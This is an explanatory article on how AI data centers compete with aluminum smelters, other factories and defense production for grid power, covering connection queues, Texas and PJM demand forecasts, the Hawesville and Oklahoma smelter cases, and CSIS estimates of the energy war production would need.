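# When AI Data Centers Compete with Defense and Industry for Grid Power

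## How does a large user get electricity, and why is there a queue?

A data center is a building full of computers that store information and run software for people elsewhere. Technology companies now build the largest ones for artificial intelligence (AI), with specialized chips for training AI models and answering users' requests. One such site can need as much electricity as a city, a level of demand that used to come mainly from heavy industry. Aluminum smelters, steel mills, arms factories and military bases draw on the same grids, and in many places those grids have no spare capacity. Where that happens, whoever applied last has traditionally had to wait, whatever the electricity is for. Governments and grid operators in North America, Europe and Asia are now reconsidering that rule, in some cases to protect national defense.

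### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a user draws electricity at a given moment. Energy is the total drawn over a period, much as distance is speed added up over time. Engineers measure power in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW), and large amounts of energy in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a user that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

Queues form mostly because lines and transformers can carry only a limited number of megawatts at once. A factory that runs at full load on only a few summer afternoons therefore needs as much grid capacity as one with the same peak load that runs day and night.

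An ordinary data center draws 10 to 25 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). A large AI site can draw more than 100 MW, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households do. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a study by Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) from the consultancy Grid Strategies, puts the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 1.2 GW.

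An aluminum smelter is a good comparison because it runs almost without pause. One that uses 11 TWh a year draws about 1.26 GW on average (11 ÷ 8.76), roughly what a very large AI campus needs from the grid. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that two companies plan to build a smelter in Oklahoma, the first new one in the United States since 1980. The match is not exact. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data center belt, reported that its large data centers used on average 82% of their peak in 2024. At that rate, the Abilene campus would use about 8.6 TWh a year, somewhat less than the 11 TWh smelter, but would need nearly as much grid capacity.

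### How much data centers use

Data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, and use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expected total use of about 950 TWh in 2030. Its newer projection, in *The Stated Policies Scenario*, a chapter of the November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, is about 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

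Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, when global consumption was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, but they cluster in a few regions. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, modeled the 2030 demand of six large technology companies and found that fewer than ten regions would hold nearly two thirds of it. In Ireland, that demand would come close to half of what local power plants could supply. Their model rates Texas as comfortable, which fits badly with what has happened there in 2026, but it compares demand only with power plants and leaves out the wires that deliver the power.

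The United States is the extreme case among large countries. Data centers account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030 but more than half of American growth, according to IEA estimates cited in Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*. Wilson and colleagues added up the forecasts that American utilities and grid operators file with their federal regulator and found that peak demand is expected to rise by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030. Three years earlier, the five-year forecast was 24 GW. About 90 GW of the growth comes from data centers, about 30 GW from industry and manufacturing, and perhaps 10 GW from oil, gas and mining. Homes, shops, electric vehicles and other uses add about 30 GW.

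Both main figures are uncertain. Wilson and colleagues think the utilities overstate data center growth by about 25 GW, since forecasts based on chip shipments are closer to 65 GW. Texas accounts for about half of the industrial growth, and 8 GW of that is hydrogen production, whose future depends on federal policy.

Other analysts' figures are much higher. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that 451 Research, a market research group, puts the grid power supplied to American data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025 and 183.2 GW in 2030. The group's previous forecast for 2025 was too low. But a constant draw of 64.4 GW would use 564 TWh in a year, more than the IEA counts for all data centers worldwide. The most likely explanation is that 451 Research measures something closer to the capacity available to data centers than to their average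 draw.

### Generation, wires and a contract

A large user needs enough power plants, enough grid equipment and a contract. The power plants must be able to cover the user's demand even when everyone else's is highest. The grid equipment includes the high-voltage transmission lines that cross a region and the substations that link them to the site. The contract sets how much power the user may draw, at what price, and who pays for new equipment.

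A large user's grid connection, power supply and rates are settled through separate processes, so a signed connection agreement does not mean that anyone has built the power plants. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from an American clean energy nonprofit, explains that the connection process checks only the wires. Generation has to come through power markets or the utility's long-term plans, and regulators set electricity rates in separate proceedings.

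Some forecasts already show too little generation for large new customers. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas will have no matching generation online by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). A large load is a single customer big enough to need its own grid study, often 20 MW or more. Ascend's percentage depends on how many of the requests are real, which is uncertain. Another consultancy, ICF, expects no spare capacity for growth after 2027 in Texas or in the territory of PJM, the regional grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*). New power plants also have their own interconnection queue, and getting through it can take up to four years, according to the trade association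 American Clean Power.

### From application to switch-on

The steps are similar across the United States, though names and deadlines differ. A developer first tells the local utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage, and when service should start. Requests above about 20 MW normally go on to the owner of the transmission lines, because the smaller wires that serve homes and shops could not carry the load.

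Engineers then do a series of studies, each more detailed and expensive than the last. RMI compares the process to designing a house, from a rough estimate through to blueprints. The feasibility study gives an approximate cost and date, based largely on engineering judgment. In the system impact study, the most important one, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and simulate difficult hours, such as a summer or winter peak, often with a line or power plant out of service. If the simulated grid violates a reliability standard, they design equipment to fix the problem. On a crowded grid, that equipment may be far from the site. A facilities study then produces the specifications, prices and schedule that builders work from.

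These studies alone do not take years. SnoPUD's *Large Load Interconnection Application Process* (2026), from a public utility in Washington State, gives about one month for the feasibility review, 30 days for the applicant to decide whether to continue, and five to eight months for the impact study. The impact study fee starts at $10,000. In New York, according to National Grid's *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, the utility does a first screening, the state's grid operator issues the impact study, and the utility then estimates the cost of the works to an accuracy of +30% to −15%.

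If the price still looks acceptable, the user signs an interconnection agreement and usually posts a deposit or other financial security. Construction follows. The user normally pays in full for the equipment that serves only its own site. Grid owners typically spread the cost of wider grid reinforcements, known as network upgrades, across all their customers, although some charge part of it to the new user.

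The last step is energizing, when engineers test the equipment and the grid operator allows the user to switch on, which can happen in stages. Texas's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), requires a plan that lists each increase in demand and its date. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) states that approval of the studies does not guarantee permission to switch on.

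Most of the lost years go into construction. A developer can put up a data center in 18 to 36 months, while the grid works take five to ten years, according to Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, a survey of the engineering literature. Waiting times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Some owners have finished a data center and then been unable to plug it in. The delay depends heavily on the place, as figures that Song and colleagues collected show:

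| Location | Operating data centers (MW) | Planned (MW) | Years from planning to connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 10 |
| Tokyo | 1,200 | 1,705 | 10 |
| Virginia | 11,300 | 37,500 | 7 |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 7 |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 1,800 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Dallas | 1,800 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 750 | 998 | 2 |

In the United States, the utility normally handles a large user's request for power, while the regional grid operator, where there is one, connects power plants and plans the transmission grid. States approve the rates that users pay, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. FERC's authority over connecting large users has been unclear, but it has begun to issue orders on parts of the question. In many other countries, a national grid company runs the queue under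 rules set by the government or a national regulator.

### Why first-come, first-served stopped working

Under a first-come, first-served rule, grid capacity goes to whoever applied first. The rule is easy to check, and it spares a utility from judging whether a steel mill deserves electricity more than a warehouse. It caused few problems while demand was flat, because hardly anyone had to wait. American electricity use grew by 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% a year in the 2010s, according to Wilson and colleagues. Utilities now forecast growth of 5.7% a year to 2030.

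Fast growth alone cannot explain the queue. Electricity consumption grew by 8.5% a year in the 1950s and 7.4% a year in the 1960s, faster than anything now forecast. That growth came from millions of household appliances and air conditioners spread across the country, and utilities could predict it and build ahead of it. Today's growth comes in much larger increments. The average data center now operating in the United States draws 30 to 60 MW, while the average size of a proposed one doubled from 150 MW in 2023 to 300 MW in 2024. Requests for a gigawatt or more have become common in Texas.

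Suppose a district has room for 1,000 MW of new demand. If 20 MW factories apply one after another, fifty can connect before anyone has to wait for a new line, and the utility has years of warning. If the first applicant is a data center campus that requests 1,000 MW, it takes all the room at once. The next applicant, which might be a 20 MW plant that makes artillery shells, then has to wait perhaps five to ten years for a new line, even though the campus may not draw its full power for years.

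Grid operators generally calculate available capacity by subtracting what they have already allocated from what the lines and substations can safely carry, as Song and colleagues explain. Reserved capacity, which is promised to a customer that has not begun to use it, therefore blocks the next applicant as much as real consumption does.

The size of new projects also complicates the studies, because engineers must model each new load alongside the neighbors they expect it to have. In Texas, once a project has advanced far enough, every later study in the area must include its load. ERCOT says this is a common reason for redoing a study already under way, since adding or leaving out one gigawatt-scale neighbor can change the result significantly. When several large projects seek connection in one area, each can force the others to be restudied. Under stricter rules that took effect in December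 2025, a project counts in its neighbors' studies only after its own studies are complete, its agreements are signed, its security is paid and its construction has been given the go-ahead.

*Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), by ESIG, a nonprofit network of power engineers, traces much of the trouble to procedures that utilities never designed for loads this large. Utilities used to handle every request on their own, and unclear lines of authority did little harm while growth was gradual and spread out. ESIG recommends that, above a certain volume of requests, utilities study them in groups instead of one at a time. Britain, Germany and Texas have moved toward giving priority to the projects readiest to build, and Denmark has paused new applications.

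### Duplicate and speculative requests

An early place in the queue can save a developer years, and applying costs little compared with building a data center. Developers therefore apply early, sometimes before they have a tenant, the money or firm control of the land. Some also submit the same project to more than one utility, planning to build wherever they get approval first. Because utilities do not share their lists consistently, the same megawatts can be counted several times. Projects that do get built can also inflate the total, because data centers often start with a larger connection than they need and add servers gradually, as the IEA points out.

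Requests for grid power can far exceed what could be built, as they do in Texas. The state's queue of large users had reached 438 GW by June 2026, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August the estimate was 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than forty times New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW. 451 Research expects all the data centers in Texas to take 13.5 GW in 2026.

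ERCOT's recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT itself says they are wrong because of the influx of data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). In August Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed the first round of its new review process.

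It is hard to predict how much of a queue will be built. By November 18, 2025, 5,302 MW of large loads had been switched on in ERCOT since 2022, about 2% of the total in its process. That share is a poor guide to how many projects will eventually succeed, because most requests had not yet reached the stage of a submitted study. For data centers in general, Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50 to 60% of capacity would come online as planned, as *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts the projects stuck in connection queues worldwide at more than 2,500 GW, but that figure includes power plants and batteries as well as users.

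Even if nine tenths of the data center requests in the Texas queue in June 2026 failed, the rest would total about 39 GW, nearly three times the demand 451 Research expects from the state's data centers in 2026. Failed requests also take up engineers' time, and ESIG warns that a utility may build lines and substations for a project that never opens, which raises the question of who pays for them. ESIG proposes making it harder to hold a place in the queue by requiring proof of control over the land and payments at each stage, and by penalizing late withdrawals.

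## Are data centers outbidding aluminum smelters and other factories?

Factories and data centers compete for places in the connection queue and for long-term power contracts, and in many regions they share the cost of keeping enough power plants available. A factory that cannot get a connection or an affordable contract never opens or reopens, while one that already has power may keep all of it but pay more. Aluminum offers the clearest evidence on lost contracts, because electricity makes up so much of a smelter's costs. The evidence on higher bills comes mainly from PJM's region, where an independent market monitor has estimated how much data centers add.

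### What a smelter can pay for power

Smelters make aluminum by dissolving alumina in very hot salt and passing an electric current through it to strip out the oxygen, which takes about 14 megawatt-hours (MWh, one megawatt for one hour) per tonne. Alcoa runs two of the four American smelters still operating. Its finance chief, Molly Beerman, said in December 2025 that the company looks for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centers pay more than $100 (S&P Global, 2026). In *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power*, Gallucci reports that the Aluminum Association, the industry's trade group, estimates a new smelter needs a 20-year power contract at $40 per MWh or less. Contracts with American wind and solar projects cost $50 to $60 at the time.

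Century Aluminum, which runs the other two smelters, expects a London Metal Exchange price of $3,150 a tonne for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Hupp (2026), in *Century Aluminum Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Set against that price, the power bill looks like this:

| Power price per MWh | Power cost per tonne | Share of the metal price | Yearly bill at 11 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $420 | 13% | $330 million |
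| $40 | $560 | 18% | $440 million |
| $50 to $60 | $700 to $840 | 22% to 27% | $550 million to $660 million |
| $100 | $1,400 | 44% | $1.1 billion |

For a smelter that uses 11 TWh a year, the difference between $40 and $100 per megawatt-hour is $660 million a year. Six years of that would pay for a new $4 billion plant.

Companies such as Microsoft have signaled they would pay $100 for power from nuclear and gas plants, but not every data center necessarily pays that much. The $40 ceiling dates from 2025, when aluminum was cheaper. The London price averaged $3,226 a tonne in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% in a year, according to Aluminium Bahrain's *3rd Quarter Results*, so it was about $2,620 a year earlier. Power at $40 cost 21% of that. At $3,150 a tonne, the same share would cover power at about $48, which is still below the cost of new wind and solar power.

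American smelters also earn a premium over the London price, and tariffs on imported metal have raised that premium. S&P Global put it at 96.80 cents a pound in the Midwest in early January 2026, or about $2,130 a tonne, nearly four times its level a year earlier. The increase, roughly $1,600 a tonne, is almost twice the extra $840 a tonne that a smelter would spend if it paid $100 a megawatt-hour for power instead of $40. On paper, a smelter in early 2026 could have paid data center prices and still been better off than in early 2025.

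A lender who needs 20 years of steady income cannot rely on a tariff, because a president can change it at any time. In July 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation that lowers the tariff on primary aluminum, which is made from ore rather than scrap, for companies that invest in American smelters, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Trump Offers to Cut Aluminum Tariffs in Exchange for Investment*. In *Can America smelt again?*, Estibill Zalaquett, Gelsomino and Patel modeled a new American smelter for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. They concluded that investors would get an attractive return only if power prices fell well below current industrial rates or the premium on American aluminum rose far above its historical norm.

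### The Hawesville smelter

The aluminum smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, opened in 1969 and closed in 2022, before the AI boom. Its owner, Century Aluminum, blamed the price of natural gas, which had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and never restarted the plant.

In 2024 Century's chief executive, Jesse Gary, said he was looking at northern Kentucky for a new smelter, and the company later won a federal grant of up to $500 million toward it. More than a year after announcing the plan, Century still had no site. Matt Aboud, its head of strategy, said in May 2025 that electricity was not available at the fixed long-term price a smelter needs. In January 2026 Century chose Oklahoma instead. It then announced the sale of Hawesville to TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centers. The site has high-voltage lines, a live substation and about 480 MW of available power,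 with the potential for more, according to Plautz.

In July the AI company Anthropic signed a 20-year, $19 billion lease at the site, according to Skibell's *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (2026). *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports that the campus will supply up to 401 MW to computers and that the first phase should open in the second half of 2027. Regulators had approved a 482 MW power supply agreement by late August, according to *TeraWulf* (2026), from the German investor site Traderzeitung. By mid-November the engineering company Fluor had a contract to build three data center buildings there, Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) reports. If the schedule holds, TeraWulf will go from purchase to operation in under two years, while a new grid connection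 alone takes about seven years in Virginia.

The lease allows a rough comparison of revenue per MWh. Anthropic's annual rent averages $950 million, or about $226 for each of the 4.2 million MWh that a 480 MW connection could deliver in a year. A smelter that uses 14 MWh to make a tonne of aluminum worth $3,150 earns $225 per MWh at the London price, or about $377 with a premium like January's. The smelter has to pay for alumina, electricity and workers out of that revenue. TeraWulf also has large costs, including about $4 billion of construction.

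The Hawesville smelter is weak evidence that data centers close smelters, because no data center had a part in its 2022 shutdown. It is better evidence that they keep closed smelters from reopening. A continuous 480 MW would be enough to make about 300,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, nearly half of the roughly 670,000 tonnes the United States made in 2024. But Century probably would not have used the power. It left Hawesville shut for more than three years, even after the United States doubled its aluminum tariff to 50% in June 2025, and expanded its Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina instead.

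Other idle smelters may go the same way. Alcoa has been in talks to sell a closed smelter in New York to a bitcoin mining company, part of a plan to sell ten closed or curtailed sites to the technology industry, according to Canary Media (2026). In 2025 the country's idle smelters could still have made 601,500 tonnes of aluminum a year with cheap enough power. A company that sells a smelter site also gives up its grid connection, so anyone who later wants to smelt aluminum in the area has to apply for a new one.

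### The Oklahoma smelter

Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), owned by the sovereign wealth funds of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, announced its Oklahoma project in May 2025. It signed a nonbinding agreement with Governor Kevin Stitt's office for more than $275 million in incentives, including discounts on power. EGA made the project conditional on a competitive long-term power supply and began talks with the local utility, Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO).

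Oklahoma looked like a good place to find one. It had the fourth-lowest average electricity price in the country in 2024, and wind turbines generate more than 40% of its power. PSO had also just bought a 795 MW gas plant near Tulsa to meet its customers' growing demand. That plant could cover less than two thirds of the roughly 1.26 GW the smelter would draw on average. It was already running, so the purchase gave PSO more power to sell but added none to the regional grid.

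Century joined the project in January 2026, and the partners raised the planned output to as much as 750,000 tonnes a year, more than all existing American smelters produce. At the time, the Oklahoma Department of Commerce said that power negotiations were progressing and that construction should start by the end of 2026. In late April the partners still had no deal. According to the Tulsa Flyer (2026), PSO was still working out how to serve the plant in June and said the smelter would pay for the infrastructure it needs.

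In the latest update, on Century's third-quarter earnings call, Gary told investors that the partners had largely agreed on the main financing terms and were moving toward final documents for the power contract, Hupp reports. Eighteen months after EGA's announcement, they had neither signed that contract nor made a final investment decision.

By then the plant faced obstacles besides power, some of them perhaps larger. In June the city council of Inola, the small town where the plant would stand, imposed a moratorium on smelter permits. In September it voted unanimously to extend the moratorium to April 2027 and hold a referendum on the project. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, is suing to block the plant on environmental grounds, and a federal judge has sent the case back to state court, as he wanted. Scheyder (2026), in *Explainer-What’s next for Trump’s aluminum smelter project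 in Oklahoma?*, also reports that Stitt suggested moving the industrial park outside the city limits, though state law requires local approval for that. The companies have promised to cut the plant's planned fluoride emissions by 37%. Unless they get around the moratorium, they cannot begin construction in 2026.

Annie Sartor, who runs the aluminum campaign at the advocacy group Industrious Labs, told S&P Global that Century's two-year search for electricity shows how hard industrial-scale power is to find. The search does show that power at a price smelters can pay is scarce, but not who took it. None of the reporting on Oklahoma identifies a data center that bid for the electricity EGA wants, and PSO has kept negotiating with the smelter.

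### What data centers add to a factory's bill

A factory with a secure connection still has to help pay for enough power plants to meet demand. PJM secures them through a capacity market, an auction that pays plants to be available in a future year. Electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's region has about 31% of American steel capacity and 12% of semiconductor fabrication capacity, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited in Sofi (2026), *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*.

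The auction for 2027/2028 brought in about $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the result after removing existing and expected data centers from the forecast of peak demand and leaving the supply of power plants largely unchanged. Revenue in the recalculation was about $6.5 billion, or 39.6%, lower. Data centers that PJM expected but that were not yet running accounted for about $6.2 billion of the difference.

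That last figure matters for factories because some of the expected data centers may never open. PJM buys capacity up to three years ahead, using forecasts that duplicate requests can inflate. It now screens large requests for duplicates and for how likely they are to go ahead, but any remaining overestimate will still raise the bills of steel mills and households.

Several things limit what the $6.5 billion can show:

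- The auction had a maximum and a minimum price, and it cleared at the maximum of $333.44 per MW per day. The minimum stopped the price from falling further in the recalculation, so the monitor thinks its figure is well below the full effect.
- Without the restricted demand curve that came with those limits, the monitor estimates that revenue would have been about $26.3 billion. The cap therefore hid part of the shortage.
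- Holding supply fixed probably pushes the other way. If generation had grown faster, the same data centers would have raised the price less.
- The total also includes capacity bought for the data centers themselves. It is a mistake to read all $6.5 billion as an extra charge on everyone else.

The numbers are the monitor's own, and PJM has not adopted them.

At a capacity price of $333.44 per MW per day, a factory that needs 100 MW at peak hours will pay about $12.2 million for the 366 days from June 2027 to May 2028, before any charge for reserve capacity. If it runs at full power day and night, that comes to $13.89 per MWh. A smelter that wants power at $30 to $40 per MWh would spend at least a third of its target price on capacity, before paying for electricity or delivery. A factory that runs at full load only eight hours a day, including the hours that set its charge, would pay three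 times as much per MWh, nearly $42.

Data centers account for only part of this. In the monitor's calculation, the price could have fallen by at most 39.6%, which would save the 100 MW factory up to about $4.8 million a year. A smelter running around the clock would save about $77 per tonne of aluminum. That is a real cost, about 2.4% of the metal price, but less than a tenth of the $840 per tonne difference between a $40 contract and a $100 one.

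Some factories can avoid part of the charge by using less power at peak times. Gallucci describes a titanium-melting plant in West Virginia that uses its own solar panels and batteries so that it draws on the grid mainly in off-peak hours. In New Zealand, the Tiwai Point smelter is paid to cut output in dry seasons, when the country's hydropower runs low. When Australia's grid is under stress, the government pays Alcoa to stop some of its production for about an hour at a time.

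### How much of the decline can data centers explain?

American aluminum smelting was shrinking long before anyone built an AI data center. In 1980 the country had 33 smelters that could make almost five million tonnes a year (Home, 2025). By 2000 it had 25, which produced 3.7 million tonnes. Production was about 1.6 million tonnes a decade ago and is about 700,000 tonnes now, so around 70% of the fall since 2000 came before the mid-2010s. Home, a metals columnist at Reuters, blames high power prices for most of the closures. The Aluminum Association mostly blames the federal restructuring of electricity markets that began in the late 1970s. Cheap Chinese metal did further damage after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

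The recent closures are harder to judge. A Missouri smelter with capacity for up to 30% of national supply closed in 2024, when data centers were already growing fast. But the average price of power for American industry rose by 24.9% between 2015 and 2025, or only about 2.2% a year. Prices differ widely between regions, and the average is a poor guide to what a company would pay for a new 20-year contract.

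The smelters that survive are doing well. Beerman said she did not think Alcoa was competing directly with data centers for power at its existing smelters, though any new smelter would struggle against buyers who can pay far more. Gary reported that Century's plants returned to full capacity in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time in more than a decade, although production at Mt. Holly was still settling down after its expansion. AI is part of the reason, because data centers and the grid equipment that serves them use a lot of aluminum, and their builders have kept buying it at record American prices. The AI boom can therefore help an existing smelter with a good power contract, even though it makes new smelters harder to build.

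The claim is stronger for new smelters, but data centers are not the whole explanation. Even if no technology company would pay more than $60, a smelter that needs $40 still couldn't buy power from a typical new wind or solar farm. It would need an old, cheap source such as a hydroelectric dam, or a subsidy. Finding affordable power would already be difficult, and data centers make it nearly impossible by taking the remaining cheap power and pushing up the price of the rest.

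The same reasoning applies less strongly to factories that use less electricity for each dollar of product. Utilities expect industry and manufacturing to add about 30 GW of peak demand by 2030. Some of that demand will never appear, but the forecast suggests that factories in general are not being shut out. Sartor says only the largest technology companies seem able to get large power contracts. Her description fits the smelters she works on better than steel or chip plants, where the price of power is a smaller obstacle.

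Measuring crowding out properly would require comparing factory openings, closures and output in places with many data centers and in similar places with few. The comparison is difficult because data centers and factories both look for cheap power, spare grid capacity and friendly state governments. Data centers could appear to help manufacturing in a region that attracts both, or to hurt it in a region where old industry has just closed and left its substations behind, as at Hawesville. The market monitor's calculation avoids this problem because it changes only data center demand, but it measures the price of capacity, not steel or aluminum output.

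### Should the highest bidder get the power?

The economic argument for letting the market decide is that power should go to whoever gets the most value from it. If a data center will pay $100 for a MWh and a smelter can pay only $40, moving the power to the smelter would destroy value. Aluminum is also easier to import than electricity. Each imported tonne saves about 14 MWh of domestic power, and Quebec can make the metal with hydropower that the United States does not have. Estibill Zalaquett and colleagues note that data centers often accept higher rates and shorter contracts than smelters, which suits utilities. Other customers can gain too. PSO says the Oklahoma smelter could help lower rates if it paid enough toward the system's fixed costs, and a customer that paid more would help more.

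Competition from foreign metal does not prove that American smelting is inefficient. Sartor points out that nearly all smelters outside the United States have some form of government backing, usually affordable power. Gallucci reports that the price Canadian smelters pay for electricity often moves with the price of aluminum, so they pay less when aluminum prices are low. An American smelter that pays the market rate for power therefore competes with companies that do not. An economist might answer that the United States should accept the cheap metal anyway, which is reasonable in normal times.

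Supporters of domestic smelting worry mostly about crises. The United States imports about 60% of the primary aluminum it uses, some of it for fighter jets, and in 2026 the war with Iran cut supplies from the Gulf. A smelter's owner earns nothing extra for being able to supply the military in a crisis, so the owner's bid for electricity doesn't include that benefit. Smelters therefore get less power than they would if someone paid them for that ability. Politicians often cite jobs too. Gary says the Oklahoma plant would create more than 1,000 permanent direct jobs, while the data center at Hawesville should employ only a fraction as many people as a new Kentucky smelter would have.

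The amount of electricity the defense argument justifies depends on whether it covers only high-purity aluminum or ordinary aluminum too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awardee to Build First American Aluminum Smelter Since 1980* puts the Oklahoma plant's potential output at more than 500,000 tons a year, including about 20,000 tons of high-purity aluminum suitable for national defense. At 14 MWh per ton, smelting those 20,000 tons would take a steady 32 MW, about as much as a fairly small data center, though refining the metal to high purity would take more. The case for the other 1.2 GW has to rest on ordinary aluminum for vehicles, ships, power lines and everything else a country needs in a long war. The United States uses about five million tonnes a year, nearly four times what the new plant and the existing smelters could make together.

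AI companies can also make a security argument. Joe Quinn, who directs a center for strategic industrial materials at the group SAFE, told S&P Global that economic growth and technological leadership are national security issues and that the country needs both industries. He wants more transmission lines, with federal leadership to speed up the work. But if grid projects take five to ten years, new lines will come too late to determine who gets the power in 2028.

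A government that accepts the defense argument could subsidize the smelter's power. Lowering the price for an 11 TWh smelter from $55 to $40 per MWh would cost about $165 million a year, so a $500 million grant, the size of Century's, would last about three years. Lowering it from $100 would cost $660 million a year, and the same grant would last nine months. Taxpayers would bear that cost openly. If the government instead gave the smelter legal priority for power, the cost would fall on whichever data center had to wait, and it would not appear in any government budget.

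## Could military bases and arms factories run short of power?

The defense argument for cheap smelter power depends partly on how much energy a war would take. In March 2026, three researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, estimated that the national total would be small but could still cause trouble in a few regions. Military bases already have grid connections, but they buy almost all their electricity from civilian utilities, which almost everywhere have no duty to serve a base first.

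### The energy needed to build weapons

CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, by Joseph Majkut, Alexander Palmer and Raj Sawhney, covers three levels of arms production. In the baseline scenario, factories make slightly more than they do today. In the buildup scenario, they make enough for each military service to reach its stated goals for ships, aircraft and other forces. Where a service has no stated goal, the scenario uses a level that policy analysts consider ambitious but achievable. In the war rate scenario, the whole country mobilizes for a war of about five years in the Indo-Pacific.

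The researchers based the war rate on loss estimates from published wargames and the growth of American arms production in World War II. They wanted the hardest case for the energy supply, though several analysts have argued that a mobilization against China would come nowhere near that scale. They also assumed that only energy would limit production, although experts they interviewed expected budgets to run out well before energy did.

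They then estimated the embodied energy of each weapon, meaning all the energy it takes to produce its materials, from mining the ore to finishing the metal or component. For each weapon they listed the main materials by weight, multiplied each weight by the energy needed to make a kilogram of that material, and multiplied the result by the number of weapons built in a year:

yearly energy = weapons per year × kilograms of material per weapon × energy per kilogram, added up over all materials and weapons

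Published figures for the energy needed to produce a kilogram of material are 25.3 megajoules (MJ) for steel, 155 for aluminum, 286 for carbon fiber, 361 for titanium and 748.8 for electronics with many circuit boards. Producing the materials for a hypothetical missile with 300 kg of aluminum, 100 kg of steel and 20 kg of electronics would take about 64,000 MJ, or 18 MWh, most of it for the aluminum. Ten thousand such missiles a year would take about 178,000 MWh, equivalent to a steady 20 MW.

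Making all the weapons in the study at the war rate would take 17.4 petajoules a year. That is about 4.8 TWh, or 550 MW if factories used it evenly through the year. The baseline is roughly 110 MW and the buildup scenario about 200 MW. Going from the baseline to the war rate would add about 440 MW. Munitions and unmanned systems account for about 60% of the war rate total, naval vessels for 24% and combat aircraft for 15%.

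The split by material also shows how little metal is involved. Dividing each material's total by its energy per kilogram gives an approximate weight:

| Material | Energy at the war rate (terajoules) | Share of total | Equivalent steady power | Approximate weight (tonnes) | Growth from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum | 7,068 | 41% | 224 MW | 46,000 | 10 times |
| Electronics | 3,572 | 21% | 113 MW | 4,800 | about 4 times |
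| Steel | 3,428 | 20% | 109 MW | 135,000 | 3 times |
| Titanium | 1,968 | 11% | 62 MW | 5,500 | about 4 times |
| Carbon fiber | 309 | 2% | 10 MW | 1,100 | not given |
| Everything else | about 1,055 | 6% | 33 MW | not given | not given |

Aluminum grows fastest because the war rate relies on large numbers of cheap, expendable weapons. One of them, an unmanned boat called the modular autonomous surface craft, accounts for nearly half of the combined rise in aluminum and electronics between the buildup and war rate scenarios. Much of the extra electronics goes into precision-guided weapons such as the JASSM cruise missile. CSIS expects that factories could increase output of such weapons faster than output of crewed ships or aircraft, and possibly faster than the local grid could expand.

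### A small total next to data centers

Developers plan 48.5 GW of data centers in PJM's region alone, according to CSIS. The 550 MW for war production is about 1.1% of that, and not much more than the 482 MW that regulators approved for the campus at Hawesville. If only a tenth of the planned data center capacity were built, it would still need almost nine times as much power as the war rate scenario.

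The 550 MW figure also overstates the electricity involved, because embodied energy includes coal, gas and other fuels. Producing a tonne of aluminum takes 43 MWh of energy (155 MJ per kilogram), but a smelter uses only about 14 MWh of electricity to make it. The rest goes into steps such as mining and refining the ore. Smelting the 46,000 tonnes in the war rate scenario would take a steady 73 MW, a third of the figure in the table.

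However, the researchers think their total is too low. They used energy figures for civilian materials, which may take less energy to make than military grades. They also covered only some of the weapons a war would need and left out final assembly. It's hard to say how much these gaps matter, but even if the true figure were five times as high, it would be about 2.8 GW, less than 6% of the demand from data centers planned in PJM's region.

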